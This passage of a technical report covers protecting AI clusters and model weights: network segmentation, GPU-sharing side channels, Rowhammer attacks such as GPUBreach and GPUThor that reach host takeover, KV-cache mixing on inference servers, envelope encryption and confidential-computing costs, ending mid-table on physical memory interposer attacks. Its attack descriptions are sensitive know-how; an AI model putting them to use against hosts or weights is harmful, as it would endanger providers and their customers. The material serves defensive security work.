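Suppose a provider has 128 servers with eight GPUs each and rents half to company A and half to company B. Each GPU has its own network card, so each company's partition contains 512 cards. In Juniper's design, GPU 1 in every server connects to one switch, GPU 2 to another, and so on. Juniper's largest switch for this purpose has room for 64 servers, so each company can have its own eight switches.

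The matrix shows which zone may open a connection to which. The zone in the left column starts the connection, and replies can always return.

| From | To access | To management | To A's GPU servers | To B's GPU servers | To storage | To internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Login portal only | No | No | No | No | – |
| Access | – | Job requests to the scheduler | A's users, to their own jobs | B's users, to their own jobs | Users' own files | Approved transfers |
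| Management | Yes | As each service needs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Updates, through a proxy |
| A's GPU servers | No | Scheduler, name lookups and logs | Same job or project | No | A's files for the current job | Approved addresses, through a proxy |
| B's GPU servers | No | Scheduler, name lookups and logs | No | Same job or project | B's files for the current job | Approved addresses, through a proxy |
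| Storage | No | Logs | No | No | Between storage servers | No |

Administrators enter the management zone through their own gateway, which the matrix leaves out. GPU servers may not open connections to the access zone, because that would let an intruder on one of them attack the login servers that everyone uses. Notebooks still work because the portal opens the connection to them.

Keeping the matrix accurate is harder than writing it. Moving one server from A to B means moving eight cards to another partition, changing the server's front-end port and storage permissions, and erasing it in between. After each change, the provider can run a small program in every zone that tries to connect to all the other zones, then compare the results with the matrix. This check can find forbidden connections that succeed, which are security holes, and permitted connections that fail, which may soon stop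 someone's job.

### How far a stolen notebook login goes

An intruder with the login of a researcher at company A opens a notebook on one of the company's GPU servers. On a flat network, where every machine can connect to every other, the intruder can use the notebook to look for open dashboards on the other 127 servers, try known flaws against their BMCs and attempt to mount the shared file system. They can also send any checkpoint they find directly to an outside address.

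On the segmented network, the portal can require a second factor as well as a password. An intruder who steals the researcher's active session bypasses the second factor and can do whatever the researcher can. The consequences are worse if the intruder also exploits a driver flaw to gain administrator rights on the server.

| Target | Flat network | Segmented, with the researcher's rights | Segmented, with administrator rights on one server |
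|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher's data and checkpoints | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable |
| Other jobs at company A | Reachable | Blocked by the per-user firewall | Possibly reachable |
| Company B's servers | Reachable | Blocked by switches | Blocked by switches |
| BMCs | Reachable | Blocked | Possibly the server's own |
| Internet | Any address | Approved addresses | Approved addresses |

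An intruder with administrator rights on a server can bypass some of the barriers because they rely on information from that server. The per-user firewall queries the sending server to find out who owns a program, and the intruder can falsify the reply. The intruder can also forge RDMA packets to other servers in company A's partition, as in the ReDMArk tests. The barriers in switches, storage servers and DPUs still work because the intruder does not control those devices. Servers can usually communicate with their own BMC through an internal connection, which is another reason to stop BMCs from connecting to each other.

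Segmentation gives the least protection to data the researcher was allowed to use. If that includes the latest checkpoint, the intruder can already reach the model and might be able to copy it out with a permitted file transfer through the portal. Company A can reduce this risk by keeping production weights out of notebook sessions and requiring a second person to approve large downloads.

### Checking every request or trusting the job

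Security specialists disagree about whether to check connections between servers running the same job. Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust, which would mean checking every connection, whereas NIST's supercomputer overlay treats the servers as trusted.

The first performance reason to trust the job is the number of transfers. In a ring of 512 GPUs, each GPU sends 1,022 times during an all-reduce, for a total of more than half a million transfers. No central service could approve each one without stopping the training. Encryption could authenticate packets without a central service, but Prout and colleagues say that IPsec tunnels add significant overhead and negate many of the features that make fast network cards fast. They also cite the patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, which slowed systems by 15 to 40 percent. A 15 percent slowdown would add about 95,000 GPU-hours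 to a run the size of Solar Open's.

Bedrock's packet checks increased request time by about 3 percent, which supports the case for stricter checks. Even if a whole run slowed by that much, the loss would be about 20,000 GPU-hours, and the actual loss would be lower because GPUs spend only part of their time waiting for the network. An operator protecting a very valuable model might accept that loss.

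The security benefit of checks between servers depends on how the attacker gets in. All the servers in a job run the same code with the same user's rights, so a malicious package is probably on every one of them from the start, and checks would achieve little. Checks are more useful if the attacker has entered one server through a firmware or driver flaw and wants to interfere with the others.

Guo and Tomlinson go too far in writing that zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing the model "even if one component is compromised." In the Solar Open run, each copy of the model was spread over ten servers. A compromised server that passed every zero-trust check would still hold about a tenth of the model, and might be able to read the rest from a checkpoint.

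Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "zero trust." NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* uses the term for attestation of every processor that runs an operating system, including BMCs and DPUs. This attestation does not slow the exchange of gradients. Checking each request to storage or management is also practical because these requests are far less frequent than gradient transfers. Lablup's cluster, for example, had fewer than ten checkpoint events a day.

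For most training clusters, it therefore makes sense to draw the security boundary around each job. The operator can verify each server before the job starts, put the job in its own partition where possible, and remove any server whose software changes unexpectedly. GPUs within the job can then exchange gradients without further checks. An attacker could still take over a server in the middle of a long run. Authenticating every packet in the network cards would reduce that risk, but Bedrock's results are for 25 gigabits per second and don't establish the performance overhead at 400 gigabits per second.

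## Laboratory attacks on GPUs shared between customers

Network switches can separate two customers' servers, but not two customers who share one GPU, because neither customer's data has to cross the network to reach the chip. That separation depends on the GPU and its driver. Researchers test this separation by running an attacker's program and a victim's program on the same card, or on neighboring cards, and measuring what the attacker can read, infer or change. As with the network tests, a success shows that an attack is possible on that card with those settings, not that anyone has used it against real customers.

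### Ways of sharing a GPU

Many jobs use only part of a GPU's capacity, so providers often put several customers on the same hardware.

| Arrangement | What it separates | What customers still share |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns (time-slicing) | Each program's view of memory and its time on the processors | Memory chips, caches and driver |
| Hardware partitions (MIG) | Processors and memory channels | Some circuits that serve the whole GPU |
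| Virtual GPUs | Operating systems and drivers | The card and the software that divides it |
| One customer per GPU | The whole card | The server and its NVLink connections |
| One customer per server | The whole server | Networks and storage |

When customers take turns on a GPU, a scheduler switches between their programs, typically every 250 milliseconds (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025, *GPUHammer*). Each program's data can stay in GPU memory while the program waits. To prevent programs from accessing one another's data, the GPU uses page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical memory locations. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service also lets several programs run at the same time.

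Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a card into fixed partitions, each with its own memory channels, so data from customers in different partitions never sits in the same bank, a block of memory rows that share circuitry. Virtual machines that share a card through virtual GPUs either take turns on it or use MIG partitions. How well the hardware separates them depends on which method the provider chooses.

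### Data left behind in memory

GPU programs use a small, fast area called local memory as a scratchpad. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen, 2024) showed that on some GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, one program could read what another had left there. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each read recovered about 5.5 megabytes. A single question to a language model with 7 billion parameters leaked 181 megabytes, enough for an attacker in a different container to reconstruct the model's answer.

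The fix is to clear local memory before the next program starts. Apple built fixes into newer chips, Qualcomm patched the firmware of some devices, and AMD announced an optional mode that clears the memory. Sorensen's list of affected makers does not include NVIDIA, whose GPUs run most training clusters. In its supercomputer overlay, NIST asks operators to clear GPUs between users. Operators can check whether any card has been cleared by having one program write a known pattern and a second program look for it.

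### Timing side channels

A customer sharing a GPU may be able to infer something about another customer's data from delays, even if the GPU never reveals that data directly. One method uses the cache, which keeps recently used data close to the processors. A spy program fills part of the cache with its own data, waits, and times how long the data takes to read back. A slow read means another program has pushed the data out. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier GPU experiments in which side channels leaked screen pixels and model parameters.

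Customers with separate GPUs may still share the NVLink connection between them. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) ran a sending program on one Tesla V100 data-center GPU and a receiving program on another. The sender signaled a 1 by sending heavy traffic over the link, which raised the receiver's measured time from 28,356 clock cycles to 68,368. The programs used this difference to pass a short text message without special privileges. This is a covert channel, which requires both programs to cooperate. Malware in one customer's job could use it to pass stolen data to an accomplice's program on a connected GPU, and firewalls would not detect the transfer.

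A spy can also work without the victim's help. *NVBleed* (2025) measured the delays when a victim on one GPU and a spy on another used NVLink at the same time. On the first two versions of NVLink, the delays became consistent once transfers exceeded 256 bytes. The spy could therefore detect the victim's transfers and gather information about its activity. Both versions are several generations old, so the measurements don't show how much current NVLink hardware leaks.

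*PAGE404* (2026) is more relevant to new clusters because it attacked MIG partitions, a stronger boundary, on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU. The GH200 counts memory accesses to help decide which data to move between the two, and all the partitions share the counting hardware. An attacker in one partition identified the architecture of a language model running in another and inferred some information about the user's prompt. The attacker could also learn about a customer's work on the CPU even when that customer was not using the GPU.

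None of these three experiments copied a model's weights, and losing the architecture is less serious than losing the weights. Prompts may matter more to a hospital or law firm, which could consider even a partial leak serious. The attacks probably work less well on a busy server, where other programs add their own delays.

### How repeated access flips a bit

Rowhammer is a way to change another customer's data. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks slowly, so the memory recharges every row at least once every 32 milliseconds or so. If a program accesses one row thousands of times between recharges, cells in nearby rows lose charge faster and some of their bits flip. The program does not need permission to use those nearby rows.

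Flipping one bit can ruin a model because of how computers store numbers. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. The hardware reads the exponent bits as a whole number and subtracts 15 to get the power of two.

- For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01110, which is 14. The value is 2 to the power of −1, or 0.5.
- If the top exponent bit flips, the bits become 11110, which is 30. The value is now 2 to the power of 15, or 32,768.
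- If the last fraction bit flips instead, 0.5 becomes about 0.5005.

Most weights are small numbers, so their top exponent bit is usually 0. Flipping it typically makes the weight 65,536 times as large, which can let it dominate the calculation.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, of the University of Toronto, produced the first such bit flips on a separate graphics card in 2025. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out. Hammering each of four memory banks for about 30 hours produced eight flips. They tried four of the flips on five image recognition models. Two flips hit the top exponent bit, and in the worst case ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26 percent to 0.02 percent. The other two hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

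The attack required the attacker and victim to take turns on one card, error correction to be off, and the victim to use a memory manager that immediately reused freed memory. The attacker could then free a piece of memory with a known weak bit and wait for the victim's weights to be stored there. Lin and colleagues allowed up to 50 attempts per model, though eight were enough on average to destroy almost all its accuracy. An owner would quickly notice a model that had stopped working, so the demonstrated attack is better suited to sabotage than to changing a model unnoticed.

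### From a flipped bit to control of the host

The page tables are a more useful target than the weights. In *GPUBreach*, another Toronto paper, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped a bit in an attacker's own page table so that the table pointed to the wrong piece of memory. The attacker could arrange for that piece to hold another part of the page table, then rewrite the address translations and reach all the memory on the card.

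On an A6000, the team used this access to read secret cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. They also changed one instruction in the copy of NVIDIA's mathematics library in GPU memory, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80 percent to zero. Checking the weights would not have revealed this change. By altering data that the host's GPU driver trusts, they gained administrator rights over the whole machine.

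This last step worked even with the host's IOMMU on. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device such as a GPU can access. It did not stop the attack because the attack corrupted driver data that the GPU is allowed to access. Two other teams' attacks that year, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also took over the host, but only with the IOMMU off.

All of these attacks needed error correction to be off. This was realistic, since Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with it off by default. Error correction slows work on these cards by up to 10 percent and takes about 6 percent of their memory, or roughly 3 gigabytes on an A6000.

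In August 2026, the Toronto group published GPUThor, which produces far more bit flips than earlier GPU attacks. Memory chips have a built-in defense that detects frequently accessed rows and recharges their neighbors early. Earlier GPU attacks evaded it by accessing decoy rows as often as the target row. GPUThor accesses the target row much more often than the decoys without triggering the defense.

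| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte, error correction off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The paper's headline figure, up to 23,500 times more bit flips, compares GPUThor on an A5000 with GPUHammer on an A6000. When the team ran both attacks on the same card, GPUThor produced 2,602 times as many flips on the A6000 and 143 times as many on the A5000. With error correction off, taking over a host that had an A6000 took 1.1 minutes with GPUThor and 21.9 hours with the GPUHammer method.

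### What error correction stopped

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits for checking the data. On the A6000, one extra byte protects every 16 bytes. The GPU can repair one flipped bit in that group. It can detect two flipped bits but not repair them, so it stops every program on the card. Three flipped bits can look like a different single-bit error, which leads the GPU to produce a wrong value without any warning.

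ECC stopped the earlier attacks because they rarely flipped two bits close together. GPUThor flips so many that this happens regularly. Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of an A6000 with ECC on and caused 94 detected errors that the GPU could not repair, plus one silent error. Both kinds gave them a way to take over the host:

- The silent error left the attacker's program running with a corrupted page table. The attack could then continue as in GPUBreach, even with the IOMMU on.
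- After a detected error, the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the program. This was long enough to use a corrupted page table to change the host's memory, but only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable.

The attack took about four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out. The attacker had the card to themselves and gained administrator rights on the host, so the experiment did not show one customer attacking another with ECC turned on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC turned on. But the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000, because the team rented the other three from a provider that did not let them turn ECC on.

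The same method can put a card out of service. On the A6000, GPUThor caused about one detected error an hour, and each error stopped every program on the card. If recovery takes 18 minutes, the card is unavailable almost a quarter of the time. The GPU replaces damaged rows with spares, but within 18 hours one bank had run out of spares and the card reported itself as defective. A malicious customer could therefore make a provider lose a card without reading or changing anyone else's data.

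NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, according to a notice to research computing centers from OSG (2026). According to NVIDIA, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. On the A6000, the IOMMU only limited this route, ruling out the 26 detected errors but not the silent one. OSG also warns that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem, because the flaw is in the hardware.

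Operators should watch for sudden increases in corrected errors, unexpected resets and row replacements. An alert should go off at the first unusual rise, because the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and a silent error does not cause a row replacement.

### Which cards are vulnerable

Graphics and workstation cards mostly use GDDR memory, which sits in separate chips around the GPU. The largest AI GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks the chips in layers. The Toronto group's results differ sharply between them:

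| Memory | Cards tested | Flips found |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Yes |
| GDDR6 | A10, L4, L40, RTX 3080 laptop GPU, newer (Ada) workstation cards | No |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No |
| HBM2 | A30 | No |
| HBM2e | A100 | No, using the weaker 2025 method |

These experiments flipped no bits on the data-center GPUs they tested, which were the A10, L4, L40, A30 and A100. They did not include the H100 or NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which are common in large training clusters. Earlier researchers flipped bits in HBM2 chips on special test equipment after about 20,000 accesses, so HBM is not immune in principle. The memory chips in the A100 and later HBM cards also correct some errors internally, which could hide single flips from a tester.

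The Next Web treats the A100 as an open question, since *GPUThor* warns that triple flips would still allow a takeover there. That warning applies only if an attacker can cause triple flips, and the 2025 test did not produce any. Repeating the test with GPUThor's stronger method would provide better evidence. Results can also vary between chips of the same model, so finding no flips on one card does not show that a whole fleet is safe.

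For large training clusters, timing channels are a better-demonstrated risk than Rowhammer, since researchers have shown them on the V100 and GH200. Rowhammer is a more immediate problem for providers that rent out cheaper workstation cards.

There is little evidence on whether attackers have used either method outside the laboratory. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported in 2025 that attackers were not actively exploiting GPUHammer. That report predates GPUThor, whose creators planned to publish their code on November 15, 2026, according to The Next Web. An operator could also mistake an attack for an ordinary hardware fault, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence that no attacks have occurred.

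### Tracking each user's data during inference

Many customers only send prompts to a model that the provider runs, and an inference server processes many users' prompts together. These customers cannot hammer memory directly because they don't run their own code on the GPU, but a fault in the server can mix up their data. In 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug showed some users the titles and histories of other people's chats.

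*Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a deliberate version of this fault on the inference server vLLM. The researchers used a known flaw to take control of the server and made it reuse the first user's KV cache, the intermediate results the model stores for a conversation. When two test users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, the model greeted both as Alice. The GPU ran only its normal programs, but with the wrong user's data.

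Their defense, GIFT, assumes that the inference server may be malicious. It works in five steps:

1. The user's device encrypts the prompt with that user's own key.
2. The inference server schedules the encrypted prompt but cannot read it.
3. A small, separate program called the monitor decrypts the prompt and sends it to the GPU. Only the monitor can control the GPU, and it runs only approved GPU programs.
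4. The monitor records which user owns each section of GPU memory. It updates these records as the programs run and stops any operation that would mix two users' data.
5. The monitor encrypts each answer with its owner's key before returning it to the server.

Tracking every instruction on the GPU could make programs three times slower. GIFT avoids this because inference uses a limited set of GPU programs that move data in predictable ways. The researchers work out the rules for each program in advance, and the monitor applies them on the main processor while the GPU continues at full speed.

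Shi and colleagues measured a throughput loss of at most 5 percent on a fully loaded system, with almost no added delay for users. At a 5 percent loss, a provider would need about 21 GPUs to do the work of 20. A version that also protects data from the provider, using confidential computing, lost up to 7 percent, or 10.7 percent when a smaller model drafted text for the main model to check.

The monitor has about 5,600 lines of code, compared with 146,000 in vLLM and 2.4 million in PyTorch, so it is much easier to review. But GIFT does not cover timing side channels, and a Rowhammer attack could bypass its records by changing GPU memory directly. It also requires users to install software that encrypts their prompts. GIFT is a promising defense against bugs and break-ins at the inference server, where user data has already leaked in practice, but letting strangers run their own programs on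 the same card would still be unsafe.

### Sharing rules or a dedicated server

Giving each customer a whole server is safest, but the customer then pays for it even when it is idle. If four customers each need a GPU for 20 percent of the day and their jobs can wait for one another, one shared GPU can do all the work. Separate GPUs would cost four times as much and sit idle 80 percent of the time.

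Reserving GPUs instead of sharing them can be expensive. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026), a case study of one developer at a Taiwanese company, compared running a coding agent on the company's own GPUs with paying an outside provider for access to a model. Using the company's GPUs cost 40.1 percent less than the outside service if other teams shared them, but 43.8 percent more if the company reserved them, so reserving them cost about 2.4 times as much as sharing them. The sharing took place within one company, so the figures don't measure its security, but they show why providers resist leaving hardware idle. Turning on ECC or using GIFT costs little compared with reserving GPUs.

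NVIDIA considers virtual machines suitable for most computing needs because renting out bare servers costs more to set up and clean. The researchers behind GPUThor advise against sharing a GPU between customers at all, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). Both positions are compatible with a middle course, in which each customer has a virtual machine with whole GPUs. The right arrangement depends mainly on whose code runs on the card:

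| Users | Reasonable arrangement | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers running their own code on sensitive data | One customer per server | Altered firmware when the server changes hands |
| Strangers running their own code on less sensitive data | Whole GPUs in separate virtual machines | Hypervisor flaws and NVLink timing |
| Strangers who only send prompts | One shared model, with checks on who owns the data | Faults in the inference server |
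| Teams in one company | Time-slicing or MIG, with ECC and the IOMMU on | Malicious software in one team's job |

Giving each virtual machine a whole GPU also reduces what a Rowhammer attacker can gain, because no other customer's data is on the card and the GPUThor experiments did not demonstrate a way into the hypervisor.

A provider that cannot afford to leave GPUs idle can rent out a whole card for an hour at a time, then clear its memory and check its error counts before the next customer starts. It should also give customers a different card for each rental. Weak bits differ from card to card, so an attacker who needs four days to prepare, as on the A6000 with ECC on, would have to start again on each new card. Changing cards offers little protection if ECC is off, because GPUThor can find a usable flip in less than a minute.

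## Benchmarks and attacks on encryption: protecting model weights

Giving each customer a separate GPU protects customers from one another, but not from the provider. The provider's administrators, and anyone who takes over their accounts, can still access the server's memory. A model's owner can encrypt the weights to protect them from these people, but how well this works depends on whether the weights are stored, in transit or in use.

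| State of the weights | Example | Usual encryption | Who can still read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Checkpoint files in the data storage zone | AES, the standard cipher for large amounts of data | Anyone with permission to use the key |
| Moving | A finished model on its way to another site | TLS or IPsec, with a new key for each connection | Whoever controls the machine at either end |
| In use | Weights in GPU memory | None, unless the operator turns on confidential computing | Whoever controls the server |

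Researchers have run benchmarks to measure what protecting weights in use costs, and laboratory attacks to test whether the protection holds.

### Envelope encryption

Sending a terabyte of weights to a key service for encryption would be slow, so owners usually send only a short key. This method, envelope encryption, uses two keys:

1. The storage software creates a random data key and encrypts the checkpoint with it.
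2. It sends the data key to a key management service, which encrypts it with a master key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses its keys but does not release them.
3. The software stores the encrypted data key beside the checkpoint and erases the unencrypted one.
4. To load the checkpoint, a server sends the encrypted data key to the key service. If the server has permission, the service decrypts the data key and sends it back.
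5. The server uses the data key to decrypt the checkpoint into memory.

A thief who copies the whole storage system can't read any of it. Replacing the master key also takes little computation, because the owner re-encrypts only the data keys (typically 32 bytes each), not the checkpoints.

The weak point in encrypting model weights is the permission to decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design for running models on hardware that their owner does not trust, describes an intruder who takes over a model owner's administrator account at a cloud provider. The intruder finds the encrypted weights, edits the key service's rules to grant themselves access, and uses the service to decrypt the key to the weights, all without breaking any encryption. Owners therefore have to assume that anyone who can change the rules can read the weights, as can the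 servers and staff that the rules already admit.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend recording every decryption and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights. They also warn against encrypting too much data with one key. AES-GCM, a common way of using AES, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so software must split a 1.2-terabyte checkpoint into at least 18 pieces.

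### A compromised server

Envelope encryption stops protecting the weights at step 5. An intruder who controls the server's kernel or hypervisor can wait for the server to decrypt the weights, then copy them from memory. The intruder can also use the server's credentials to request the data key, and the key service cannot distinguish this from an ordinary request. An inference server may keep the decrypted weights in memory for weeks, which gives the intruder a long time to copy them.

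The server has to decrypt the model weights because its GPUs need the actual numbers. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that it was not yet practical at the scale of AI inference. Encrypted storage therefore offers little protection against attacks like the one on NHN Cloud, where malware reached the hypervisors.

### How confidential computing works on a GPU

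Confidential computing is meant to keep the decrypted weights away from whoever controls the server. It starts with a protected virtual machine, one kind of trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives, so the provider can start and stop the machine but cannot read its memory. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

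The protection must also extend to the GPU, which is a separate device. Before data leaves the protected virtual machine, the GPU driver encrypts it and puts it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU reads the data from there and decrypts it. The GPU also blocks outside access to its own memory and turns off debugging features that could reveal the contents. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the NVLink traffic between GPUs in a server.

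Attestation gives the owner proof that these protections are switched on. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the check for an NVIDIA GPU. The virtual machine sends the GPU a random number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The GPU returns a signed report on its firmware and settings. The virtual machine traces the signature to an identity key built into the GPU, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the report with NVIDIA's list of correct values.

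The processor produces a similar report on the virtual machine. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, treats the processor as the trust anchor for the whole system. If someone can forge the processor's report, the GPU's report gives much less assurance, because the owner no longer knows what software is using the GPU.

Key release connects this proof to the encrypted weights. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, it works as follows:

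1. The protected program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and includes the public key in its attestation report.
2. It sends the report and the encrypted data key to the key service.
3. The service checks the report's signature and whether the program is an approved version.
4. If both checks succeed, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and returns it. Only the program holding the private key can open it.

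A stolen server password is no longer enough to get the data key, because the service asks for proof of which software is running.

### Where the key service should run

The design by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic involves three parties that do not trust one another: the model's owner, the user who sends prompts, and the provider that runs the hardware. All three need to agree on the program that handles the decrypted weights and prompts, so the companies suggest letting them all read its source code and using a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the code gets an identical program. Otherwise, whoever built the program could add a hidden way to copy the weights.

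The design offers three places for the key service:

| Location | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | It may already support attestation | The provider, or an intruder with the owner's administrator account, could change the rules |
| A machine belonging to the model's owner | The provider's staff cannot change the rules | The owner has to build the service securely and connect it to an outside network |
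| Inside the protected environment | The master key never leaves it | It is hard to build, and some environments have no permanent storage |

The first is the easiest, but it does not prevent attacks through a stolen administrator account. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the third.

Attestation can also succeed when it should not. If the key service still accepts an old version of the program with a known flaw, an attacker can run that version, pass the check and exploit the flaw to get the weights. The owner therefore has to remove each retired version from the approved list. The service must also refuse programs running in debug mode, because an outsider can read their memory.

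Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can also use a standard command to open a session inside a protected virtual machine, and attestation still succeeds because the machine started with the right software. They propose measuring the application separately, giving the keys only to that application and disabling the features that copy its memory. Scontain, one of the companies behind the work, makes software that does this, but the gap exists whichever product an operator chooses.

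These designs specify which attacks each part should stop, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic report no measurements or attack tests. The chief executive of Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, co-wrote the RAND report, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation.

### What confidential computing costs

Three benchmarks from 2026 compared the same hardware with confidential computing on and off. They measured only speed and did not test the security. The last column of the table shows how many GPUs an operator would need with confidential computing on to match 1,000 GPUs with it off. At a loss of 5 percent, for example, each GPU does 95 percent of its usual work, so the operator needs 1,000 ÷ 0.95, or about 1,053.

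| GPUs | Workload | Throughput lost | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, answering requests | 15.0 percent | 1,178 |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B, answering requests | 17.5 percent | 1,212 |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software, 64 requests at once | 38.9 percent | 1,637 |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software, 32 requests at once | 1.5 percent | 1,016 |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software, 32 requests at once | About 3 percent | 1,031 |
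| Eight B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 11.7 percent | 1,133 |
| Eight B200s | Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | 19.4 percent | 1,242 |

The H100 results come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), by Wang, Waqas and Smith, who work for Anonym and its parent company, Mozilla. They give the losses as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divided the difference in speed by the slower speed, while the table divides it by the normal speed.

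In the same tests, the first token took 22 percent longer to arrive from Mistral-7B and 28 percent longer from Qwen3-30B. These figures probably overstate the delay on a well-run service. Mistral-7B received ten requests a second, but at the reported speeds the server could finish only about 1.5 a second, so requests spent most of the wait in a queue. When Wang and colleagues kept the number of simultaneous requests fixed, complete answers took 12 to 16 percent longer from Mistral-7B and generally about 9 percent longer from Qwen3-30B.

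Confidential computing also made the larger model reach its limit sooner. With 32 simultaneous requests, the confidential server was already full, and the typical wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds without confidential computing. Tests on only a lightly loaded server would not reveal this slowdown. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent more capacity as a starting point.

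The B200 results come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in a low figure, but they also published the 38.9 percent loss and explained its cause. They trace the cost to three places:

- **Commands to the GPU.** Sending one command took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. The popular inference server vLLM sent about 185 commands for each round of tokens, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5. Recording the commands in advance and sending them as a group removes most of this cost.
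- **Reading back the answer.** A GPU normally starts on the next token while the server is still copying the last one. Standard software could not do this in confidential mode, so the GPU kept stopping to wait. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread helped cut the loss on one GPU to about 1 percent or less in most tests, although those tests used a different model.
- **Traffic between GPUs.** Encryption reduced NVLink's speed by about 10 to 18 percent. Software cannot remove this cost, but it can reduce the amount of traffic, for example by spreading the model over four GPUs instead of eight.

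The third overhead occurs mainly while the prompt is being processed, when the GPUs exchange the most data. In single runs, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4 percent with 256-token answers and 1.1 percent with 2,048-token answers. The 3 percent figure is therefore a poor basis for planning a service that gives short answers to long prompts.

Schambach and colleagues found a much higher overhead on an H200 running the small model Llama 3.1 8B: 62.8 percent for single requests and 35.0 percent for batches of 64. They also seem to have divided the slowdown by the slower speed, since the delay between tokens grew by 35.2 percent at the largest batch size. If so, the server lost about 26 percent of its normal throughput at that size. Overhead fell with larger batches, which fits Asad and Grunseid's explanation, because a fixed overhead per command matters less when each command does more work. Schambach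 and colleagues describe their own product's overhead as negligible, but they compare it with an ordinary confidential virtual machine, which already has this loss.

Using the newest software matters at least as much as using the newest chip. The same B200 hardware can lose 1 percent or 39 percent of its performance, so operators should test their own model with the software version they intend to use.

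### Training across several servers

Encryption slows training on one server more than inference because the GPUs exchange more data during training. Asad and Grunseid's summary says each training step takes 10 to 13 percent longer, but this range leaves out their 8-bit test, in which each step took 24 percent longer. Calculations with 8-bit numbers are faster, so the encrypted traffic takes up a larger share of each step.

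None of the three benchmarks covers training across several servers, which is how developers train large models. The overhead could be much higher in that setting. Normally, a network card reads gradients directly from GPU memory through RDMA. On the hardware that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode blocks this, so gradients pass through the main processor's memory on both servers.

That path carried about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, a fifth of the 50 that a 400-gigabit network link can carry. If each GPU in a large ring has 10 gigabytes of gradients, it sends nearly 20 gigabytes during each all-reduce. This takes at least 0.4 seconds over the network link and 2 seconds over the encrypted path. A job can hide some of this time by computing while it sends data, but probably not all of it.

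A new standard called TDISP would let a protected virtual machine use GPUs and network cards directly, without bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid expect it to restore RDMA once hardware and drivers support it, but the hardware and drivers in their test did not. Until someone measures such a system, an operator can reasonably use confidential computing for inference, but can't reliably estimate its overhead in a training run the size of Solar Open's.

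### Attacks with physical access

In 2025, three sets of results showed that someone who can open a server can cheaply defeat its trusted execution environment. The attacks all used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Hardware | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
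| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | The machine's attestation key |
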